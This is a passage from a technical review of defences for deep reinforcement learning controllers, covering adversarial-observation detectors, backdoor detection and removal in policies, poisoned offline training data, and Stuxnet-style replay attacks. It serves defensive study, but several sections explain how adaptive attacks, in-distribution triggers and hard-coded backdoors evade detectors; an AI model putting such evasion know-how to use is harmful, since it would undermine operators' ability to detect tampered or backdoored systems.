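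### Measuring the curvature around an observation

An attack program searches for a small change to the observation that makes the policy prefer the wrong action, and it usually stops where no further small change would help. In *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023) detect attacks from the shape of the policy's output at such stopping points.

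Their test starts from the action *a\** that the policy prefers at observation *s*, and the loss

J(s) = −log π(a\* | s)

which is small when the policy is confident. The detector computes the gradient ∇J, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step η based on the sign of each of its components:

η = ε · sign(∇J) / ‖∇J‖

If the loss were a flat slope, its value after the step would be J(s) + ∇J · η. The score is the difference between the actual value and this straight-line estimate:

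L(s) = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J · η] ≈ ½ ηᵀHη

Here *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. A negative score means the loss bends downwards, below the straight line. The operator first records the mean and standard deviation σ of the score in a clean run. The alarm sounds when a score is more than *t* standard deviations from the mean. The operator chooses *t* to give an acceptable false positive rate.

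For example, suppose clean scores average −0.040 with a standard deviation of 0.010, and *t* is 3. At one observation, the loss is 0.300, the straight-line estimate is 0.350, and the actual value after the step is 0.312. The score is −0.038, which is normal. At another observation, the estimate is 0.250 and the actual value is 0.252. The score is 0.002, which is 4.2 standard deviations above the mean, so the alarm sounds.

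A short calculus argument gives a reason to expect a higher score under attack. Suppose the attacker minimises J(s) + D(s), where *J* is now the loss for the wrong action and *D* is a penalty for moving away from the true observation. At a local minimum, the sum cannot bend downwards in any direction, so in any direction where *J* bends downwards, *D* must bend upwards at least as strongly. If the curvature of *D* is never more than *c*, the curvature of *J* there cannot be below −c. This limit doesn't apply to clean observations, which come from the plant rather than from a search for such a minimum. Real attack programs don't always reach a local minimum or minimise exactly this sum. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen acknowledge this but found that the scores behaved as predicted for all six programs they tried.

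They tested the detector in seven Atari games with the false positive rate set to 1 percent. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across games for three of the six programs and for two attacks they designed to evade detection. For the three programs not listed, the detection rate was at least 86 percent.

| Attack | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (a single step) | 99.4% | 100% |
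| Carlini–Wagner (a long search for a small change) | 71.3% | 98.8% |
| Elastic net (a search that favours changing few pixels) | 68.7% | 94.3% |
| Adaptive: imitates the policy's output on a clean observation | 86.3% | 98.8% |
| Adaptive: Carlini–Wagner that also lowers the detection score | 38.1% | 84.9% |

The first adaptive attack, tested in six games, reduced an older detector's detection rate to below 2 percent but lowered this detector's rate much less. The second was more effective, lowering this detector's average rate over the seven games to 63 percent, from about 86 percent for the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack.

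Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen found a trade-off between staying hidden and changing the policy's action, and they allowed the attack to lose at most 10 percent of its effect. An attacker who accepts less damage could presumably hide more often. However, their attack used up to 30,000 search steps per observation. Tekgul and Marchal needed 1.3 milliseconds for a one-step attack on a Pong policy, so 30,000 similar steps would take around 39 seconds on their hardware. That is far too slow for attacking a video game policy but fast enough for attacking a building controller that acts once an hour.

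Even a detector that catches 63 percent of altered steps with a 1 percent false positive rate provides strong evidence by the standards of this field. If an attacker alters one step in 10,000, about one alarm in 160 is real, compared with one in 1,340 for the Pong backdoor detector. At ten decisions a second, the detector would still raise a false alarm about every ten seconds, so the operator would have to combine alarms over time.

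The test also assumes that the attacker searched for a weak spot in the network. A false altimeter reading of eleven metres exploits no such weakness, because the policy responds correctly to the height it receives. The theory gives no reason to expect unusual curvature at that input.

### Counting which action follows which

A policy often acts in runs, such as several steps up followed by several steps down. An attack that keeps changing the policy's actions breaks up these runs. Tekgul and Marchal's action distribution divergence detector (AD3) uses this to detect attacks from the sequence of actions, without examining the observations.

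AD3 first records 12 clean episodes and counts how often each action follows each other action. It then runs 24 more clean episodes and measures how far each one differs from the learned pattern, using the KL divergence. For a given previous action, let *p(a)* be the learned probability that action *a* comes next and *q(a)* its frequency in the current episode. The divergence of the current episode from the learned pattern is

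KL = Σₐ q(a) · ln(q(a) / p(a))

The threshold is a high percentile of the values from the 24 episodes, or the highest value in Pong. In use, AD3 skips the start of the episode, updates *q* at every step, and raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds the threshold by a set margin during a time window.

Take a policy with two actions, "up" and "down", that repeats its last action 90 percent of the time. Under a constant attack, it repeats the last action only half the time. The divergence is

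0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

If clean episodes never exceed 0.05, the attack is obvious. Now suppose the attacker disrupts only a quarter of the steps. The policy then repeats its last action 80 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5), and the divergence is

0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

With a quarter of the attacks, the divergence falls to less than a tenth of its previous value, and no alarm sounds.

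Short episodes can instead cause false alarms. After only ten steps, a clean policy has about a 7 percent chance of having switched at least three times. Three switches in ten steps give a divergence of 0.15, which is three times the threshold. AD3 therefore waits before it starts checking for manipulation.

Tekgul and Marchal tested five attacks on three policies in each of three games. They report precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall. AD3 scored perfectly on both in all 15 Pong cases and in 12 of the 15 Freeway cases. In the other three Freeway cases, it raised no false alarms but missed 20 to 50 percent of the attacked episodes. In some of these episodes, the policy changed its action in as few as 20 to 30 percent of steps, which left little for AD3 to detect. The policy's score also stayed high in at least one of the three cases, so some of the missed attacks did little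 harm.

AD3 performed worse in Breakout, where an episode under attack could end after 112 steps. AD3 skips the first 60 steps in this game and evaluates a window of 40, which leaves little time to raise an alarm. For one policy, 30 percent of its alarms were false under four of the five attacks, and under the fifth both precision and recall fell to 0.2. If half of the test episodes were clean, a precision of 0.7 with perfect recall means that AD3 wrongly flagged about 43 percent of clean episodes. In the slides for *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Tekgul, Wang and colleagues describe AD3 as "not effective in Breakout", with a high false positive rate for two of the three policies.

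Even the perfect scores should be read with some caution, because each is based on ten episodes. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of clean episodes would still have about a 6 percent chance of raising no false alarms in ten. Tekgul and Marchal also searched for the settings that scored best in each game, which tends to inflate the results.

AD3's designers acknowledge that an attacker who knows about it could attack less often, but they say the attack would then do less damage. The 2017 selective attack casts doubt on this claim, because it was no less effective when limited to a quarter of the steps. AD3 has not been tested against that attack, but the two-action example suggests that AD3 would have trouble detecting it.

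Delay also limits AD3's use, since a car would need a warning much sooner than AD3 gives one in Pong. There, AD3 skips the first 400 steps, which take about 27 seconds if each step is one decision and the agent makes 15 decisions a second. Tekgul and Marchal show that this is fast enough to save a game of Pong, as an agent that suspended play at the alarm lost none of the ten games under any attack.

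### Repairing the observation after an alarm

An alarm is easier to tolerate when the response costs little. Xiong and colleagues replace a suspicious observation with a corrected one and let the policy carry on. Their detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. This one also remembers earlier observations. It trains only on clean data, so it should rebuild normal readings well and altered ones badly. The alarm sounds when the largest error in any single reading exceeds a threshold:

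maxᵢ |oᵢ − o′ᵢ| > C

where *oᵢ* is a received reading and *o′ᵢ* is the rebuilt one.

A second autoencoder, the denoiser, corrects observations only after an alarm. It trains on pairs of altered and true observations and learns to recover the true one from the altered one. Xiong and colleagues create the pairs by running two attack programs on recorded data, which produces them without making a robot fall.

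The tests used five simulated robots, with two policies for each. In clean operation, the worst detector raised a false alarm on one step in 20. A false alarm only replaces a good observation with a slightly inaccurate copy, and the defended policies kept 91 to 100 percent of their normal reward. The same false alarm rate would make the detector unusable if every alarm stopped the robot. In most cases the detector missed fewer than 4 percent of altered observations.

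The repair worked better for some robots than for others. Under one attack, a simulated humanoid's reward rose from 431 without the defence to 4,849 with it, compared with 5,438 when there was no attack. In the worst case, a four-legged robot's reward rose from −157 to only 1,042, about a fifth of its normal 5,538.

Xiong and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks that aim to mislead the policy and the denoiser while keeping the detector's error low. In the worst case, reward fell 28 percent below the level the defence had achieved against ordinary attacks, but in 23 of 40 cases it rose, once by 63 percent. They attribute the increases to random elements in the defence and to the difficulty of fooling several networks at once. However, an attacker who knows more should be able to do at least as much damage, if only by reusing the ordinary attack. The increases therefore also suggest that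 the adaptive attacks were far from the strongest possible, and that the true worst-case drop is probably larger than 28 percent.

Mittag and colleagues warn that autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct abnormal input too well. The error is then too small to raise an alarm, so the denoiser cannot act.

### Checking what drives a drone's decisions

An altered image may wrongly cause a drone to turn, even if the turn itself is not unusual. In *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hickling, Aouf and Spencer (2022) try to detect such alterations by measuring how much each input contributes to each decision. Their policy steers a simulated drone through an obstacle course, using a depth image and position data to set its forward speed and turning rate.

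The measurements are SHAP values, which approximate the Shapley value from game theory. The Shapley value divides a result among the players who produced it by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which they could have joined. Suppose a drone has two inputs, the obstacle and the goal's bearing, and turns at 0 degrees per second with neither, 4 with the obstacle alone, 2 with the bearing alone, and 10 with both. The obstacle adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so its value is 6. The bearing adds 2 or 6, so its value is 4. The two values add up to the full 10. An image has far too many pixels for this calculation, so Hickling and colleagues use a faster method that works backwards through the network.

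Hickling and colleagues built two detectors on these values. The first treats the contributions of the image's pixels as a picture, which an image-recognition network classifies as attacked or clean. The second uses contributions from a layer inside the policy, where there are fewer values to compute, and tracks them over ten steps with a network that has memory. The attack reduced the share of completed courses from 97 to 35 percent. The first detector was 80 percent accurate and the second 91 percent. The second was also faster, and the researchers report that it can run in real time.

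Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in one figure. If both error rates were 9 percent, false alarms would be almost as frequent as with the Pong backdoor detector. A network that learns to separate attacked from clean data also needs examples of attacks, and it may not recognise a new kind. Hickling and colleagues cite a 2020 detector for image classifiers, also based on SHAP values, whose detection rate was above 90 percent for most attacks but only 12.6 percent in its worst case.

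### Access, delay and computing cost

The operator can choose only among detectors that suit the available data and time.

| Detector | What the operator needs | Earliest alarm | Extra work per decision | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual foresight (Lin and colleagues) | Clean recordings, the policy's outputs | Same step | One frame prediction, one more run of the policy | Five Atari games |
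| PEDM (as tested by Mittag and colleagues) | Clean recordings of readings and actions | Same step | Many predictions from several networks | A simulated lunar lander |
| Curvature test (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen) | The policy's weights, a clean run | Same step | One gradient, two runs of the policy | Seven Atari games |
| AD3 (Tekgul and Marchal) | A list of actions | After hundreds of steps in Pong | Updating a table of counts | Three Atari games |
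| Detector and denoiser (Xiong and colleagues) | Clean recordings, the policy's weights to create training attacks | Same step | One autoencoder, and a second after an alarm | Five simulated robots |
| SHAP with memory (Hickling and colleagues) | The policy's weights, examples of attacks | After about ten steps | SHAP values, one small network | A simulated drone course |

A company that buys a controller as a sealed unit could still use AD3 and PEDM, which need only its inputs and outputs. The curvature test and the SHAP detectors need the controller's weights, so the manufacturer would have to build in the detectors or hand over the weights.

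The curvature test should fit easily into the 17 milliseconds between frames. It needs one gradient, as does a one-step attack on a Pong policy, which took 1.3 milliseconds on a workstation with a graphics card. The small computer on a drone would be slower.

Readers can't rank these methods by their detection rates, because AD3's figures apply to whole episodes, most of the others apply to single steps, and each team chose its own attacks. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Tekgul and Marchal tested an attacker who knew about their detectors. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen did, and their detection rates fell in every game.

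All these results come from games or simulators. Lin and colleagues stayed with games partly because it is difficult to alter what a physical robot observes at every step.

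## Detecting hidden backdoors in a policy

An acceptance test reveals a backdoor only if the trigger appears during the test. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained two policies to cross a small grid without stepping into lava, and planted a backdoor in one of them. The trigger was a group of lava squares arranged in a cross, and when it appeared, the backdoored policy walked into the lava. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both policies were about 95 percent accurate, so a buyer could not distinguish them by test scores alone.

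A backdoored policy acts like two policies in one:

π(s) = π_fail(s) if the trigger has appeared, and π_win(s) otherwise

Here π_win performs the task the buyer ordered, while π_fail causes the damage. Longer testing adds little because a trigger can be extremely specific. A 3 × 3 pixel patch with 256 grey levels has about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patterns, and ordinary episodes may contain nothing like the trigger. A detector therefore has to search for triggers deliberately, look for traces in the training data or the network, or monitor the policy in operation until the trigger appears.

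### Two kinds of trigger

Most detectors have been tested on the TrojDRL attack, the BackdooRL attack, or both. In TrojDRL, the trigger is a pattern in the observation, such as a small patch in the corner of an Atari screen. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *BehaviorGuard* as the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning, and say that it needs only a little poisoned training data and some changes to the rewards. The attacker sets off the backdoor by getting the pattern into the observation, for instance by altering the input data or sticking something on a road sign.

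In BackdooRL, the victim plays a two-player game, and a certain sequence of moves by its opponent triggers the backdoor. According to Vyas and colleagues, this cut one victim's win rate from 37 to 17 percent. The moves are legal and the sensors report them correctly, so checking the sensors' integrity does not reveal the attack. The same is true of the adversarial policies that Gleave and colleagues trained, although those exploited weaknesses left by accident in training rather than one planted by an attacker. Guessing the trigger is impractical because it typically lasts 25 steps and each move of a simulated humanoid consists of 17 numbers, making 425 in total.

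### Searching for the trigger before deployment

A tester can detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because a network that has learned to react to one sequence of moves often reacts to similar ones. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) use this tendency to search for triggers in two-player games. They freeze the suspect policy and train a second policy, the searcher, to play against it. The searcher first makes a short series of moves, ten in the humanoid games and 40 in a race between four-legged robots, and earns whatever reward the suspect loses. It then stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the suspect's further losses, because a triggered policy can take dozens of steps to fail visibly.

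If the loss reaches a threshold *T*, the searcher receives a large bonus, and otherwise a large penalty. For the four-legged robots, the threshold comes from 500 runs against an opponent that does nothing:

T = median loss + 4 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a run's loss from the median. The factor 1.4826 converts it into a standard deviation if the losses follow a bell curve. With a median loss of 20 and a MAD of 2, *T* is about 32. For humanoids, the search succeeds if the suspect falls over.

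Whether a trigger works can depend on the starting position, so Guo and colleagues train a separate searcher for each of many random starts. They tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean policies for each type of robot and game. Using several starts, they identified every backdoored policy and flagged no clean ones, although with 50 clean policies the actual false positive rate could be as high as 6 percent. In the hardest case, a search from a single start succeeded only 11.6 percent of the time within 2,000 rounds of training. If starts are independent, a tester would need 38 of them for a 99 percent chance of success. A thousand rounds took about two and a half hours on a graphics card, which is practical before a purchase but not in flight.

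*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for backdoors without training a second policy. It builds a tree of possible opponent moves in a simulator and scores each branch by how much reward the suspect policy loses. At each branching point, it either tries a random new move or samples near the most damaging move found so far. It does not need access to the suspect policy's weights.

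They tested both methods and random moves on humanoid and four-legged runners and on a controller for a simulated mobile phone network. The table gives the share of random starts from which each method found a working trigger within 1,000 episodes.

| Backdoored policy | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid runner | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Four-legged runner | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
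| Phone network, backdoor responds almost always | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, backdoor responds rarely | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse did no better than random moves on the four-legged runner, a comparison its designers had not made. On the humanoid it scored 60.9 percent, lower than the 80 percent originally reported. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to their using 1,000 episodes instead of 3,000. Neither the backdoored policies in normal play nor the clean policies produced a false detection.

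A search that finds no backdoor is only partial reassurance. Suppose a buyer thinks a policy has a 10 percent chance of containing a backdoor of the hardest kind in the table. One Plan2Cleanse search that finds nothing lowers that to about 3 percent. More searches lower it further, unless the trigger is a type the program keeps missing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that rare triggers may stay hidden.

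Both methods also look for lost reward, so they can miss a backdoor that does damage without lowering the score much. A surveillance drone might fly its whole route and earn a nearly full score but skip one building. Chen and colleagues note that a tester can add other signs of failure to the score, but the tester has to think of them first. Guo and colleagues concede that PolicyCleanse is sensitive to adaptive attacks, although they argue that these attacks make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice.

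### What BIRD and the provable defence assume

BIRD, a method from 2023, tries to reconstruct the trigger and then retrains the policy to remove the backdoor. According to Chen and colleagues, it needs the policy's weights and clean data. Guo and Huang say it also needs the value network, a second network that estimates future reward during training. A finished policy can run without the value network, so a supplier might not deliver it.

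BIRD also relies on abnormal rewards, as does SHINE, a 2024 method that likewise reconstructs the trigger and retrains the policy. Yu and colleagues tested both against an attack that keeps its changes to the training rewards within bounds. They measured how much of the lost performance each defence restored, with 1 meaning a return to the clean level. BIRD scored 0.88 against ordinary attacks and 0.64 against the bounded attack, while SHINE scored 1.07 and 0.72.

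In 2022, Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence that has a mathematical guarantee and leaves the policy unchanged. It collects clean observations and computes the directions in which they vary, which form the "safe subspace". A filter then keeps only the components of each new observation along those directions. Suppose a drone has two altimeters that always agree in clean operation. If the trigger is a three-metre difference between them, the filter removes it by replacing both readings with their average. But a trigger in which both altimeters read exactly 77 metres would pass through unchanged, because the readings agree.

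The guarantee therefore holds only if the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues tested this in the Atari game Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen, as its designers had reported. It did not remove a trigger consisting of one missing tile, in a place where the game's rules make a gap practically impossible. Missing tiles are normal in Breakout, so the gap lay within the safe subspace and reached the policy. Vyas and colleagues call this an in-distribution trigger because it looks like an ordinary part of the scene, though it almost never occurs naturally.

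Researchers disagree about how much the filter harms performance when no trigger is present. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it cut the Breakout score from 445 to 212 and increased the time for 1,000 episodes from 14 minutes to 77. Chen and colleagues, who used a different scoring scale, found a drop from 22.9 to only 21.5. Chen and colleagues also failed to reproduce SHINE's published results, even after corresponding with its first author, whereas Yu and colleagues found SHINE among the strongest defences. These disagreements give buyers reason to be cautious about rankings in which one team has set up its rivals' methods.

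### Poisoned training data

A supplier can deliver a backdoored policy without knowing it. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns entirely from recorded data, often published by someone else. In *BAFFLE*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022) altered 10 percent of the records for three simulated robots and one driving task, then trained policies on them with nine different algorithms. Performance fell by an average of 3.4 percent without the trigger, and by 47 to 65 percent, depending on the task, when the trigger was present for 20 steps. Further training on clean data barely helped.

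Gong and colleagues tried to find the altered records with two methods from image classification. Both feed the data through the trained network and examine the activations in its second-to-last layer. Activation clustering sorts the activations into two groups and marks a group as poisoned if it contains less than 35 percent of the data. The spectral method looks for records that stand out along the direction in which the activations vary most, and removes a fixed number of them. Gong and colleagues set that number at 1.2 times the number of poisoned records, which a real defender would not know.

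They report F1, a score that combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The table gives the results for activation clustering.

| Task | Average recall | Average F1 | Best F1 among the nine algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 17% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | 13% | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 36% | 0.21 | 0.82 |
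| Carla-Lane (driving) | 50% | 0.42 | 1.00 |

For the first two robots, average precision was between 5 and 12 percent. Flagging records at random would have had a precision of about 10 percent if a tenth of the checked records were poisoned, as in the training data. The spectral method did about as badly on the robots, with an average F1 between 0.08 and 0.22. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, identified only two of the 36 poisoned policies.

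The averages include some successes, however. On the driving task, activation clustering was perfect for one algorithm, scored above 0.9 for two others, and found nothing for three. Gong and colleagues suggest that the driving trigger, a white patch on the image, was easier to spot than the triggers for the robots. The data were the same for every algorithm, so someone checking a dataset could train policies on it with several algorithms and inspect each one. It would be hard to know which result to believe, though, because some of the failed runs also flagged many clean records.

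### Unusual activity inside the network

Vyas and colleagues looked for a signal that remains detectable when the trigger looks normal. They compared the activations of 256 neurons in their lava-crossing policy with the goal in view and with the trigger in view. Some neurons responded very differently, even though both scenes consisted of ordinary squares.

Their detector needs only clean episodes. It records the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 such episodes and sets a normal range for each neuron, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. In operation, it counts the activations that fall outside these ranges and flags the episode if the count exceeds a threshold. With the 2nd and 98th percentiles as limits, 4 percent of clean activations also fall outside, or two to three of the 64 neurons in an average step, so the threshold has to allow for them.

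With those limits, the detector caught 92 percent of the episodes that contained the trigger and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the clean ones, for an F1 of 0.94. The highest AUROC is 0.96 in the paper's introduction but 0.98 in its results. These are good results for such a simple method, but if one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 34 would be real.

The figures are also the best results from 720 settings (nine sets of limits with 80 thresholds each), which Vyas and colleagues could compare because they had the trigger. An operator without the trigger can use clean data to choose a false positive rate, but cannot find out which setting will catch the most attacks. The study also covers only one policy and one trigger in a small grid world. The detector classifies whole episodes, so the policy may enter the lava before an attack is detected.

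### Judging each step with PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang's PolicyGuard, whose error rates in Pong the earlier false-alarm calculations used, checks each step as it happens and does not need the policy network's weights. The operator first runs the suspect policy in a clean environment and records 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. A recurrent network then uses each observation and action, along with information from earlier steps, to compute a point *h*. Similar situations should produce points that are close together.

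The operator then fits a Gaussian process to these points. This is a statistical model that attaches a variance to each of its predictions, small near the data it has learned from and large far away. The model learns to predict the final reward of an episode, but PolicyGuard uses only the variance. It measures the similarity of two points by

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2γ²)

which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. To save computing time, the model summarises the clean data in a limited number of representative points. With only one such point *z*, and leaving out a correction for the model's own uncertainty about its fit, the variance would be

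variance = 1 − k(h, z)²

A step γ/2 away from *z* then has a variance of 0.22. A step 2γ away has a variance of 0.98, so the model has learned almost nothing about it.

The model works with complete episodes, but a detector in operation has only the steps so far. Guo and Huang address this with what they call pseudo trajectories. At step 50, for example, PolicyGuard takes the 50 real steps and attaches steps 51 to 200 from a clean recording. It repeats this with many recordings, computes the variance at step 50 each time, and averages the middle half of the results to get the anomaly score. The method worked best with at least 64 recordings.

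Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps score higher on average than clean ones, assuming that triggered steps lie farther from the clean data than clean steps do. This assumption contains most of the conclusion, and attackers try to violate it when they design triggers to look normal. The case for PolicyGuard therefore rests on the experiments.

The experiments used three Atari games with pattern triggers and four two-player games with action triggers. Guo and Huang scored only the first four steps after each trigger, when there is still time to prevent a loss. In addition to ordinary backdoors, they tested hard-coded ones, in which an "if" statement switches from the normal policy to a separate, harmful one when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC.

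| Detector | Pattern triggers | Action triggers | Hard-coded, pattern | Hard-coded, action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | – | 0.482 | – |
| SCALE-UP | 0.841 | – | 0.476 | – |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | – | 0.500 | – |
| PolicyCleanse | – | 0.718 | – | 0.503 |
| SHINE | 0.819 | 0.796 | 0.826 | 0.810 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.878 |

The detectors STRIP and SCALE-UP come from image classification. STRIP beat PolicyGuard on ordinary pattern triggers, but it needs the policy's probability for every action, while PolicyGuard needs only the action the policy takes. For the hard-coded backdoors, Guo and Huang replaced Neural Cleanse with a version that works without the weights.

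Four of the six detectors did no better than chance on hard-coded backdoors. Guo and Huang explain that the backdoor bypasses the learned network, so methods that reconstruct triggers have nothing to work with. A trained network also reacts to inputs that nearly match the trigger, and a search can use those reactions to get closer, whereas an "if" statement can require an exact match. Exact matching may also defeat STRIP, which blends each observation with other images and checks whether the decision changes, because blending could destroy the pattern and leave the backdoor inactive. SHINE and PolicyGuard kept working, probably because they examine what the policy does after the trigger, regardless of how the attacker implemented the backdoor. SHINE, however, has to wait until the episode is over.

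### Newer and adaptive attacks

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against Q-Inception, a 2025 attack with pattern triggers. The AUROC was 0.843 in Pong and 0.864 in Breakout, so by that measure Q-Inception is about as easy to detect as TrojDRL. The error rates used earlier come from the Pong test. In Breakout, PolicyGuard did slightly better, catching 80 percent of triggered steps and wrongly flagging just under 10 percent of clean ones.

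In PolicyGuard's adaptive test, the attacker had a copy of the fitted model. In two humanoid games, the attacker chose harmful actions close enough to the victim's normal ones to get a normal detection score, then tried to train a backdoor that produced them. With up to 40 percent of the training data poisoned, the policy didn't learn the backdoor. Above 40 percent, it did, but it also played noticeably worse without the trigger, and the detection scores of triggered steps rose well above normal. In Breakout, the attacker designed a patch to keep the detection score low, but PolicyGuard still reached an AUROC of 0.837.

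These results are encouraging, but the attacker had only one try. After the attack, Guo and Huang fitted a new model to the new policy, and they suggest that the Breakout patch failed partly because it was tuned too closely to the old one. An attacker could keep adjusting the backdoor and refitting the model until the score stayed low. The attacker trains the policy and can run PolicyGuard on it in private, so only time and money limit the number of attempts.

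Yu and colleagues' BehaviorGuard monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. For each action *k*, it records the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability in clean operation. At every step, it then computes

score = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

If a policy normally gives "up" a probability of 0.90 and "down" 0.10, both with a standard deviation of 0.05, then probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 score 1, while 0.60 and 0.40 score 36. The AUROC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games. BehaviorGuard fully restored performance against the attack with bounded rewards that weakened BIRD and SHINE, because it does not use rewards.

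After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing each of the policy's actions with probability one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same step in earlier clean episodes, regardless of the current situation. This can work in an Atari game that unfolds in much the same way each time, but a drone cannot safely repeat the turn it made 300 steps into an earlier flight. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who try to keep the detection score low.

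They also report that backdoored policies have unusual action probabilities even when no trigger is present. If this holds generally, a buyer could recognise a backdoored policy before the trigger appears. But the buyer would need a trustworthy policy for the same task to compare it against. A baseline taken from the suspect policy would already include the unusual probabilities, so they wouldn't stand out.

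### Buying a policy from a supplier

Nearly all these methods require a clean environment, meaning a simulator or test site where the trigger does not appear. Guo and Huang call this assumption standard and acknowledge that it may fail when the test environment differs much from the real one. PolicyGuard learns normal behaviour from recordings of the suspect policy itself, so if the trigger appears during recording, the harmful behaviour counts as normal too.

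A defence ministry should not get its simulator from the company that supplied the policy, because an attacker inside that company could tamper with both. A test range also resembles a war only roughly. Unfamiliar terrain, damaged sensors and enemy tactics can all make a clean policy depart from its recorded behaviour. In Guo and Huang's tests, PolicyGuard tolerated small random disturbances of the observations but became much less accurate when they were large. A detector calibrated in peacetime could therefore raise the most false alarms in the first days of fighting, when they would do the most harm.

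An enemy who knows of an action trigger could activate the backdoor by flying a certain manoeuvre in view of the drone, without breaking into any system. The closest test for this is to search for such triggers with a simulated opponent before deployment. Plan2Cleanse can run on a sealed product if the ministry has its own simulator.

The purchase contract determines which other checks are possible. With a sealed unit, the ministry can use PolicyGuard but not the activation detector or BIRD, because both need the weights. Activation clustering also needs the training data. Access to the code is especially useful against hard-coded backdoors, which defeat several detectors that treat the policy as a sealed box. A programmer who reads the code has a good chance of noticing a second policy and the "if" statement that activates it.

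A government can also afford methods that are too expensive for most users. In the TrojAI challenge, run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA and the standards institute NIST, participants build detectors from a collection of 300 policies. Vyas and colleagues consider this approach impractical for ordinary buyers because it requires training many versions of the same policy. Their own work received funding from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the UK Ministry of Defence.

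Checking how a supplier trained its policy cannot rule out every backdoor. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) deals with backdoors that enter through a software component or after training. One of these attacks, as Chen and colleagues describe it, alters the finished weights directly and needs no data, so an audit of the training data would find nothing. A ministry can guard against later changes by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights it tested and comparing it with the weights installed in each drone. A match proves that nobody has changed the weights since the test, but the comparison cannot detect a backdoor that was already there.

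## Detecting false feedback between plant and controller

An attacker who controls the connection between plant and controller can replace live sensor data with a recording of clean operation. The Stuxnet malware did this at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant in Iran. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) reconstructed the attack from the malware's code. An early version infected the controllers that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure. It recorded their sensor values for 21 seconds, then played the recording in a loop to the controllers' own program. Meanwhile, it closed valves so that gas could flow in but not out. The program kept running, but its commands no longer had any effect. The control room screens and the alarm software received normal pressure readings while the real pressure rose.

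This is a replay attack, the simplest form of man-in-the-middle attack, because the attacker needs a recording but no model of the plant. The controllers at Natanz were conventional, but a learned controller would be just as vulnerable, since it too has only the readings it receives.

A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. Langner explains that it suspended the controller's program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating. Contrary to many accounts, it did not replay recorded values. The rotors normally spin at a constant 63,000 revolutions per minute, so a frozen value looked normal even when the malware drove them to 84,600 or slowed them to 120. Staff in the hall could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

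Simple checks can expose crude versions of both tricks. A reading that never changes is suspicious if the sensor is precise enough to register noise. The noise in a 21-second loop repeats exactly every 21 seconds, which real noise doesn't. An attacker can avoid repetition by making a longer recording, so a better test is whether the readings respond to the controller's commands.

### Testing the size of the residual

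Control engineers usually test this with a model that predicts the plant's next measurement. The residual is the measurement that arrives minus the prediction. In the notation of Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues (2026), in *DynaMark*, with *y* for the measurement, *u* for the command and *G* for the plant model, it is

rₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − G(yₜ, uₜ)

Some error is normal, so the detector scales the residual by its usual spread. For a single sensor whose normal residuals have a standard deviation σ, the score is

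g = r² / σ²

With several sensors, the score becomes *g* = rᵀQ⁻¹r, where the matrix *Q* describes how the sensors' errors vary together in normal operation. If these errors follow a bell curve, *g* follows the chi-squared distribution, which gives the threshold for any false positive rate. For one sensor and a rate of 0.5 percent, the threshold is 7.88, or a residual of 2.81 standard deviations.

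Suppose the drone climbs from nine metres, the model predicts a height of ten, and σ is 0.1 metres. A reading of 10.15 metres scores 2.25 and passes. If an attacker suddenly adds two metres to a reading of ten, the result scores 400 and sets off the alarm.

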